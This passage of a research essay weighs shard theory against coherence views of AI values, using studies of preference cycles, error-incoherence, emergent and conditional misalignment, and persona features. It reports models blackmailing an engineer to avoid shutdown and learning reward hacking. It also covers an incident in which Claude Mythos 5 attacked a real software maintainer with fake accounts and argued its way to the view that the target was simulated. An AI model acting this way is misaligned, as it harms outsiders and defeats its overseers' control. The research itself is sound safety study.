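The last figure should be at least 88 per cent under the stricter rule, yet all three figures come from one ranking. Unequal noise can't produce a cycle in the majority choices, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example of such a cycle in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

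They suggest that each model contains several consistent rankings and draws one at random for each answer, an idea they call a "parliament of thoughts". This can produce a cycle, just as majority voting can. If the three earlier rankings of A, B and C are equally likely to be drawn, the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

Chawla and colleagues fitted up to five rankings per model and tested them on pairs they had held back. In most cases the mixture predicted these at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The table gives the effective number of rankings for three of the models, where 1 means that one ranking does all the work:

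| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

This is the nearest thing to evidence for subagents in a language model, but the extra rankings may not reflect values. City populations are a matter of fact, yet describing GPT-OSS's answers about them still takes two rankings. Another model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, puts Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which the authors acknowledge is confusion about Denver. They also make no claim about what happens inside the models.

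Even if the rankings were values, they would not form a committee like Wentworth's, in which every member has a veto. In the mixture, one ranking is chosen at random to determine each answer, without bargaining. Each ranking's chance of being chosen is also the same for every question, whereas shard theory implies that these chances should shift with the situation. Researchers could test this by fitting the rankings on one set of prompts and checking whether the chances change predictably on another.

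The largest of the seven models has 35 billion parameters, so the study doesn't cover models as large as those in which Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles.

### Similar values in different models

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, even when the models come from different companies. They call this utility convergence.

The 2025 result bears on one of shard theory's more definite claims. Chan's 2022 list of the theory's main theses includes strong path dependence, which means that an agent's final values depend heavily on the order and accidents of its training. Companies train their models with different data orders, random seeds and fine-tuning. If these details mattered a great deal, large models should end up with quite different values, but they don't appear to.

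This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that the models are similar only because they learned from much the same text. If they are right, the order of training still matters less than its content, but there is room for path dependence in reinforcement learning, which is what the thesis was mainly about. The 2025 study of cognitive biases supports their explanation. It swapped fine-tuning data between models and found that the biases came mostly from the base model.

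Part of the convergence may also come from better measurement. Suppose two models have identical values, and each one's measured utilities correlate with those values at r. The two sets of measurements will then correlate with each other at r². If r is 0.5, as it might be for small models that answer erratically, the correlation is 0.25. If r is 0.95, it is 0.90, so the models would seem to converge although their values were the same all along.

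The convergence has exceptions. In Chawla and colleagues' moral dilemmas, the overall rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, two models from the same Google family, had a correlation of only 0.06. Gemma 4 tended to protect children and pregnant women, as most people do, while Gemma 3 followed no clear pattern. Models' preferences across the 500 outcomes may be similar largely because almost everyone agrees about many of those outcomes.

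A direct test would be to train the same large model several times on the same data in different orders and compare the results. If training is path dependent, the resulting models should differ clearly.

### Money now and money later

One finding in *Utility Engineering* runs against its main theme. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. They used the answers to work out how steeply each model discounts the future.

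Exponential discounting reduces value by the same factor for each month of delay, which keeps choices consistent over time. Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/(1 + 0.1n) after n months. Someone who discounts this way values $1,080 in a month at 1,080/1.1, or about $982, so they prefer $1,000 now. But they value $1,000 in 12 months at about $455 and $1,080 in 13 months at about $470, so they prefer to wait for the larger sum. Once the 12 months have passed, they will prefer the immediate $1,000.

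GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve. Across the models that gave usable answers, the hyperbolic fit improved with capability and the exponential fit got worse. More capable models therefore had fewer cycles in their preferences but showed hyperbolic discounting, a well-known human inconsistency, more clearly.

Pope and Turner tried to explain this pattern in people in 2022, which gives shard theory a weak claim on the result. They had no satisfying account of why immediate and distant opportunities would activate different shards, and they made no forecast about language models. Their mechanism also relies on a history of rewards, and a language model has no history of receiving money. Imitation is a better explanation, because people discount hyperbolically and a model that predicts human text better should reproduce the habit more exactly.

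The result is nearly as awkward for the coherence side. Arbital's page holds that people shouldn't be able to name a large inconsistency in an advanced agent beforehand, and this one has been in economics textbooks for decades. Defenders of the coherence view can reply that these models are not yet advanced enough, or that the curve isn't inconsistent, since an agent that is unsure how reliable a promise is may discount in the same way. The experiment can't rule out the second reply because it always offered the earlier payment immediately, so it never tested whether a model would reverse its choice when both payments were delayed by a year.

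### What each side had committed to before 2025

Some shard theory sympathizers had publicly taken a position that rising coherence would weaken. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a forum post that predates the 2025 paper, suggests that AI safety's focus on strongly coherent agents was a mistake, that powerful real systems are of a different type, and that shard theory describes them better. The fall in preference cycles to under 1 per cent counts against that position, at least for stated preferences.

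The 2025 result doesn't contradict what shard theory's founders forecast. Turner had already said that he expected many agents made of shards to end up maximizing expected utility. Pope's forecast was about whether an AI would pursue one goal in every context, which Mazeika and colleagues didn't measure.

How badly the result fits shard theory also depends on whether an outcome activates the same shards whatever it is compared with, which Pope and Turner left open. If it does, and shards add up their scores, then every outcome gets a fixed total. Preferences based on fixed totals can't form a cycle, so the agent would look perfectly coherent as long as the setting stayed the same. If each pair of options activates different shards instead, cycles should be common. The 2025 data count against this second version in the largest models, but not against the first. The data would have tested a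 shard theorist's prediction if one had publicly favored either version beforehand.

Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 retraction had already reversed the committee model's forecast, since it implied that capable agents should fill in the gaps in their preferences. If larger models do have fewer gaps, the new forecast had the direction right before the data came in. The retraction deserves only a little credit for this, because Wentworth and Lorell made no claim about language models or scale, and the evidence on gaps comes from forced choices. Nobody has observed any bargaining either. The models' parameters were fixed when they answered, so any deals must have happened during training, where no researcher has looked for them.

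The older view was most accurate about the direction of the trend. Omohundro and Arbital both predicted that more capable systems would be more coherent, years before anyone could measure it. They reasoned that incoherence puts a system at a disadvantage and that something would therefore remove it. But a language model that learns mainly by predicting text faces no obvious disadvantage from ranking kayaks inconsistently, so the trend may have appeared for a different reason.

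Mazeika and colleagues thank Thornley for his feedback, but Turner, Pope, Wentworth and Ngo don't appear to have published responses that compare the findings with their own earlier claims. Most later interpretations of the result have come from other people.

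## Whether failures become more erratic as tasks get harder

Omohundro and Arbital expected more capable AI systems to be more coherent, and the falling rate of preference cycles fits that expectation. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) predicted the opposite. According to his "hot mess theory", the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour serves any consistent set of goals. If he is right, a very intelligent AI that goes wrong will mostly act erratically rather than reliably pursue a goal of its own.

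### A survey of sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein tested his theory with a small survey, without telling any of the participants his hypothesis. Four people he knew listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. He asked the second group how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a hot mess.

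The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent, whether these were living creatures, organizations or machine learning models. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot study.

*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* concluded that people should worry less about a superhuman AI pursuing the wrong goal. In a forum discussion of the essay, the pseudonymous writer gwern raised the main objection, that a person may be much less coherent than an amoeba and still kill any number of amoebas by pouring bleach down a drain. Similarly, the US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence, yet it passes laws that everyone else has to obey. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this objection in suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly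 its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as effective.

That objection leaves open whether intelligence lowers coherence. Other readers doubted that the survey had measured coherence, because the raters may have favoured entities that are simple to describe. An oak tree seems coherent, but it would never learn to work a lever that released water, however dry it got. Simple responses look goal-directed only in the situations that suit them, and shard theory implies the same about reflex-like shards. The list of organizations was also open to selection bias. If people think of an organization because it is either clever or single-minded, the two qualities will seem opposed on their list even if they are unrelated in general.

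### Splitting error into bias and variance

A footnote in the essay put the hypothesis in statistical terms, and Sohl-Dickstein later joined a group that tested it on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The formulas are:

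error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

Error-incoherence ranges from 0, for a model that makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, for a model whose mistakes cancel out so that its average answer is right.

Suppose two models write code that has to pass ten tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1.

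- The first model always passes the same eight tests and fails the other two. Its error is 0.2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.
- The second model passes each test 80 per cent of the time, at random. Its average score on each test is 0.8, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its error is also 0.2, but its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2, or 80 per cent.

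Both models fail two tests per attempt on average. A rerun may well fix a failure by the second model, but never one by the first.

Hägele and colleagues used a squared-error formula like this for programming tasks. For multiple-choice questions, their main formula compared probability distributions, but a squared-error version gave similar trends.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and real software problems (SWE-bench). The researchers also asked models about safety matters, such as whether they would object to being disconnected. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. They did this work in mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger models.

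The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning. The researchers grouped questions by how long a model reasoned or how many actions it took, and found this pattern across all the main tasks and frontier models. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. On the easiest questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent, so error-incoherence fell. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In Llama 3 models, error-incoherence did not rise with size even on the hardest questions.

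Error-incoherence rose more clearly with size in an artificial task. The researchers trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. But the networks always took the step they assigned the highest probability, so a given starting point always led to the same path, and all the variance came from differences between 4,096 starting points. This variance is closer to context dependence than to variance between repeated runs, though the study uses the same name for both.

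Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 hypothesis was a forecast, since he published it almost three years before these results and they could have contradicted it. It was partly wrong, because larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. The result about reasoning length doesn't count in favor of shard theory or the committee model, because neither had predicted it.

### What the critics disputed

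Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI systems may cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a goal nobody trained them to have. The forum user RobertM replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this conclusion depends on confusing two meanings of "incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 100 per cent, although it is hardly ever wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score 0. RobertM also thought the abstract emphasized the few cases in which larger models scored higher. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest.

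The criticism of the wording was right, and the researchers largely accepted it. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", and a later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the accompanying blog post, which he said the team had written hastily, but defended the paper. He called the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence complex and the effect of task length "extremely robust". He also thought RobertM's nearly perfect model would be good to have, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next. He argued that an AI secretly scheming against its developers would show up as bias, since it would consistently produce an outcome they didn't want. RobertM answered a similar argument by saying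 that such an AI would behave well while anyone was measuring it. The test would then record no error to divide into bias and variance.

People also disagree about why error-incoherence rises with the length of reasoning. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. One commenter thought this was obvious, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But more mistakes don't necessarily make variance a larger share of the error. If the second coding model failed each test 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, its error-incoherence would fall from 80 to 60 per cent.

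Hägele and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question, split at the median length of reasoning. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

This rules out the simplest version of the difficulty explanation, but another version is still possible. A long argument may be able to support more of the wrong answers than a short one. Suppose a model gets a four-option question right 60 per cent of the time, however long it reasons. Its wrong answers are all B after short reasoning, but are split equally among B, C and D after long reasoning. Under the squared-error formula for multiple-choice answers, its error-incoherence rises from 60 to 73 per cent. It rises because more of the wrong answers are tempting, which needn't involve any change in the model's goals.

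A further experiment suggests that the length of the reasoning isn't the cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning is probably a sign that a model is struggling with a question.

### Context dependence without variance

Even if the result about length holds up, it is weak evidence for or against shard theory. Shard theory implies that a model's values vary between situations, whereas error-incoherence mostly measures how much the model's answers vary when the situation stays the same.

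Suppose two models give advice about medicine, law, travel, cooking and money, and their developers want them to recommend the cautious option every time. The first model has values that depend strongly on context. It always recommends the cautious option on the first four subjects and the bold option on money. The second model has one fixed goal, to keep the user safe, but misjudges which option is safer 20 per cent of the time in every subject.

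| | Values depend on the subject | One goal, pursued erratically |
|---|---|---|
| Bold advice about money | 100% | 20% |
| Bold advice about each other subject | 0% | 20% |
| Error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |
| Variance within subjects | 0 | 0.16 |
| Variance between subjects | 0.16 | 0 |

By the 2026 measure, the first model looks perfectly consistent even though it is the one that shard theory describes, while the second looks like a hot mess despite having only one goal.

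The last two rows separate the models correctly. If p is the probability of bold advice in a given subject, the variance within that subject is p(1 − p), and the table gives the average over all five subjects. The variance between subjects is the variance of p across the five subjects. These two values always add up to the variance of all the answers pooled, which is 0.16 for both models, so pooling would hide the difference.

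Taking a majority vote over nine answers to the same question would reduce the second model's rate of bold advice from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent, but it wouldn't change the first model's advice about money.

Real models may vary both within a setting and between settings. The shopper in the earlier softmax example followed the sweets shard 88 per cent of the time in the aisle and 27 per cent of the time at home. The variance is 0.15 within settings and 0.09 between them, so a shard-based agent can be erratic as well as context-dependent. High variance within a setting could also come from several competing rankings, if the model picks one at random for each answer as Chawla and colleagues suggest. Measuring error-incoherence can't separate this from ordinary slips.

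Hägele and colleagues did vary the context a little for GPQA and MMLU, by putting ten different sets of example questions before each question and sampling three answers with each set. Their main measure pools all 30 answers, so it counts any effect of the examples as variance. An appendix separates the effect of the examples from that of resampling, by reporting how often an answer changed on resampling and how often the majority answer changed with the examples. But the researchers chose the examples at random, and shard theory gives no reason to expect that a different set of exam questions would activate different values.

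There is a closer model for the right experiment in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which studies how language models score classroom transcripts. It divides their errors among four sources (the transcript segment, the item on the scoring sheet, the model and the type of prompt) and the interactions between them. A test of context-dependent values could work in a similar way:

1. Write a set of choices whose outcomes stay the same in every setting, so that a change of choice can't simply reflect different stakes.
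2. Put every choice into every setting, with several wordings in each and the options in both orders.
3. Ask each version about 30 times.
4. Divide the variance among settings, wordings, option orders and repeated answers, and check whether the setting affects some choices more than others.

Unlike error-incoherence, this doesn't require a right answer, which questions about values often lack. The repetitions are needed because chance alone makes settings look different. With 30 answers per setting, the erratic adviser's rates of bold advice would typically differ from 20 per cent by about 7 percentage points. With only one answer per setting, nobody could tell its slips from real differences between settings.

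Using different wordings in each setting distinguishes sensitivity to framing from dependence on context. If a model's choices vary as much between two wordings in one setting as they do between settings, its values don't depend on the setting in the way shard theory describes.

Before running the test, researchers would also need to use the model's training to predict which settings should make it bolder or more cautious. Shard theory's forecast would fail if the settings made no difference beyond chance, or if the differences were unrelated to what training had rewarded.

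## Values that differ between conversation and autonomous work

Nobody appears to have run that test in full. In the closest substitutes, safety studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained a model to behave well or badly in one kind of situation and then observed it in another. The two situations were often chat, where a model answers someone's questions, and agentic work, where it uses software tools by itself for many steps. Anthropic, for example, had done most of its safety training in chat. If training ties values to situations, as shard theory describes, much of the benefit of that safety training should disappear when the model works alone.

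### Safety training that stayed in chat

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had roughly this problem. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional situations where they could reach their goals only by doing harm, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The models often did harm, although their developers had trained them not to.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause. They considered whether Anthropic had rewarded bad behaviour by accident, or whether training in other skills had had side effects, but reinforcement learning made the models behave better, which counts against both ideas. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which was chat without tools, hadn't covered situations like these, so the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction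 about dangerous AI.

One remedy from Kutasov and colleagues fits shard theory well. They added descriptions of tools to existing chat exercises, even though the tools were no help with the user's request. Models trained on these exercises behaved much better in agentic tests. The researchers also made the accompanying instructions more varied, so the tool descriptions may not explain all of the improvement.

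Another experiment fits it badly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with better reasoning about values | 30 million | 3% |
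| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats in which Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

A small set of conversations in which Claude itself had nothing to decide worked as well as 28 times as much text about the scenarios, whereas the simplest version of shard theory implies that practice in nearly identical scenarios should help most. The quality of the advice was essential. When the researchers left out a final step of having Claude rewrite its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19 per cent. This looks like the top-down influence of accepted arguments, which ErisApprentice thought shard theory leaves out.

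Training on the scenarios themselves had narrower effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. So the effects of safety training can be limited to situations close to those it covers or extend well beyond them, and shard theory gives no way to predict which.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

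Researchers can control the training situation more tightly by deliberately teaching a model bad behavior. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Shard theory gave no particular reason to expect that breadth, with the bad behaviour appearing even in answers to plain questions. The theory does imply that bad behaviour learned while coding should be strongest while coding, and it was. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the study, Owain Evans reported that every model gave more misaligned answers when the questions were formatted like the training data.

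Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that adding harmless training data removes misalignment on ordinary questions but leaves it on questions that contain cues from the harmful data. In one experiment, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes containing something poisonous. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time. It did so 8.7 per cent of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

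The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked questions unrelated to programming, with or without an instruction to format the answer as Python text.

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
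| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, the format of the question affected misalignment far more than the amount of bad training data did. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code reduced misalignment more than mixing the two did. Only 0.41 per cent of answers to questions in the Python format were then misaligned, but this was still about ten times the rate for plain questions.

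Any system that learns from examples might pick up a rule like "poison the fish dishes", since the data contain exactly that rule. But the rule doesn't cover advice about the maritime industry. Something more general than a recipe had become associated with the sea, which is closer to a context-dependent value.

Another experiment helps show what kind of resemblance matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 harmless examples. During training, they instructed it, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to stop bad behaviour from spreading by making it look appropriate to the training context.

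The resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the original instruction but shares most of its words. If the models were working out which character the user wanted, this wording should have made them less likely to call themselves Hitler. The result is consistent with a learned influence that responds to situations that look familiar.

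The models also differed greatly from one another, although their training runs differed only in the random seed. With the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90 per cent of the time. At least for this kind of training, this supports strong path dependence, which Chan lists among shard theory's theses. A different inoculation instruction gave much more uniform results.

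These were small, artificial training runs. Dubiński and colleagues point to a more realistic case, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which Anthropic's Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025. It studied models that learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning. One was still misaligned in some contexts after later training on human feedback.

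### The same model, asked and acting

The most direct comparison of what a model says with what it does followed an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents attacked real people or organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

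Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the scope of the exercise who would suffer real consequences. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it questions about the maintainer.

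After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The true rate is probably at least 89 per cent, because a model with that rate would continue in all 25 runs only about one time in 20.

Facts about the maintainer changed Mythos 5's answers but not most of its actions. When the researchers also added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

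Six of the seven models in the main comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

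The reported questions were about facts, such as whether the maintainer was real and whether an attack would hurt anyone. A model whose only goal was to finish its task could answer them truthfully and attack anyway, so the result doesn't establish that the model has one set of values for answering questions and another for doing tasks. To show a conflict of values, the researchers would need to ask the model what it ought to do or would do next, and compare its answer with what it did. The experiment does rule out the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because nobody had told it the truth.

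Mythos 5's reasoning was also biased towards concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed favoured this conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes argued that the date of 2026 showed that its surroundings were artificial, although the year really was 2026. The longer it spent on the attack, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. But another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime, and judged that this evidence suggested the maintainer was real in 18 of 25 runs and simulated in only one.

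In September Anthropic had already reported "biased reasoning" of this kind, along with recklessness, in separate incidents involving its models. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, because it helped models finish their tasks. A shard for finishing tasks might bring to mind reasons to continue, much as Pope and Turner's juice shard brings to mind the taste of juice. The theory's mechanism fits this later observation well, but the fit is a retrodiction, and the evidence about Mythos 5's training is indirect.

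### Characters that models already know

The main rival to shard theory is the idea that a cue makes the model play a different character, an idea janus proposed in *Simulators* in 2022. By 2026, researchers had looked for such characters inside models.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature, or pattern of internal activity, that represents a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did the same in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. By strengthening a single feature, they could get a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

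That suggests models learn these characters from ordinary text, before anyone rewards them for bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by finding persona-related directions in a model before any misaligned training and comparing their effects with those of random directions. Evans's talk provides similar evidence, since base models, which have never been trained as assistants, also became misaligned after training on insecure code.

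In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers produced broad misalignment by putting harmful answers in the prompt, without any training. In susceptible models, the effect was greater when the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult. Because no training had reinforced a new habit, the prompt must have brought out something the models could already do, plausibly playing a character.

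Kutasov and colleagues tested the idea on Claude. Sonnet 4 misbehaved noticeably more in a sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspected that under another name the model predicted the AI would behave as AIs do in fiction. If so, training on stories about AIs that behave well should reduce misbehaviour. They trained a model on such stories, leaving out scenes like those in the tests, and misbehaviour fell. In a larger version that added documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This is one of the few cases in which researchers derived a prediction from a theory of context-dependent behaviour and then tested it.

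The name result is less decisive because Claude's safety training used the name Claude. A shard theorist could therefore treat the name as part of the situation that strengthened the relevant shards.

Some researchers combine the two ideas. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only when the right cue is present. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, Evans said that a motive to maximize training rewards might lie partly outside the assistant character. On that view, the model would have both a character and something very like a shard.

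Not every researcher thinks that misaligned models have simply changed character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. The paper proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving how the model answers questionnaires when playing various characters. If the assistant still turned harmful, a change of character could happen without that damage.

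### Telling four explanations apart

Each of the four explanations for these findings makes different predictions about what would change a model's behaviour in agentic work:

| Experiment | Shards | Characters | Failure to generalise | One goal, different beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward finishing tasks more heavily, but only in agentic work | More misconduct there, little change in chat | Little change, unless it alters the character | Little change | More misconduct wherever it helps the goal |
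| Keep the name and format, but describe a different character | Little change | Large change | Little change | Little change |
| Convince the model that its surroundings are real and nobody is testing it | Little change | Little change | Little change | Large change |

Shard theory's claim that an influence is strongest in situations like those that reinforced it dates from 2022, well before any of these studies. Applied to safety training, it implies that good behaviour rewarded in chat should be weaker in agentic work. Pope and Turner didn't draw this conclusion in their essay, though Turner came closer in his diamond story, which contrasts training with deployment. The advice experiment gave evidence against that conclusion.

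Pope's 2023 forecast that AI systems wouldn't pursue the same goal in every context does better, because it fits a model that is harmless until someone mentions the sea. But the forecast doesn't favour shard theory over the view that models play characters, because characters also change with the context.

Neither Pope nor Turner appears to have claimed any of these results as support for shard theory, and AISI's report doesn't cite the theory. The best test would reward one copy of a model more heavily than another for finishing agentic tasks, then compare how both behave in agentic work and in chat. The existing evidence is mixed. Reinforcement learning improved the behaviour of the models that Kutasov and colleagues studied, while AISI suspects that something in Mythos 5's training favoured convenient conclusions but doesn't know enough about that training to tell what.

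*Simulators* implied that prompts would change a model's apparent goals by changing which character it imitates, and the story experiment confirmed a more specific version of this. To test whether characters or shards explain behaviour better, researchers could change only the description of the character, then keep the description and change only the features that resemble training. If changing the description has the larger effect, that favours characters. The opposite-meaning instruction in the Hitler experiment was an early test of this kind, and its result favours shards.

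Safety training may fail to generalise from conversation to autonomous work. Both Kutasov and colleagues and AISI offer this explanation, which requires no special theory of values, since machine learning researchers have long known that models do worse in situations unlike their training. It predicts that wider training will close the gap, as the added tools seem to have done. Unlike shard theory, it implies that a model in a situation its safety training didn't cover will behave like a copy that never had safety training, so comparing the two would test the explanation.

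This explanation doesn't fit emergent misalignment well, because there a model applies a lesson too broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to be bad in general more easily than they learn to be bad in one narrow way. Shard theory doesn't fit this well either, since it suggests that models would learn the narrow lesson first.

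A model with the same goal everywhere might still act differently in one setting if it believed that setting was only a test. In that case, changing the belief should change the behaviour, as people who worry about deceptive AI predicted long before 2026. AISI's replay is the best attempt so far to test this, and Mythos 5's behaviour stayed the same. That counts heavily against the most charitable version of this explanation, in which Mythos 5 wanted to avoid hurting real people and merely thought there weren't any.

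This evidence counts less against the model having a single goal of finishing the task, and answers to questions may not reveal what a model believes while it works. The replay was also a simulation. Mythos 5 considered in only 9 per cent of runs whether the results of its actions were simulated, so suspecting a simulation probably doesn't explain its persistence.

For newer models, beliefs about being tested are harder to dismiss as an explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 other simulated hacking challenges, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60 per cent of the time. Its successor Mythos 5.1 did so 0.3 per cent of the time, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in 2 per cent of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude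 Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the improvement.

A model that suspects it is being tested may be more willing to attack if it thinks the target is simulated, but less willing if it thinks someone is checking its conduct. Researchers would need to vary these two beliefs separately, for example by telling some copies that the target is simulated and others that the test is about their behaviour. The more readily models recognise such experiments, the harder it will be to tell whether the setting changed their values or only their guess about who was watching.
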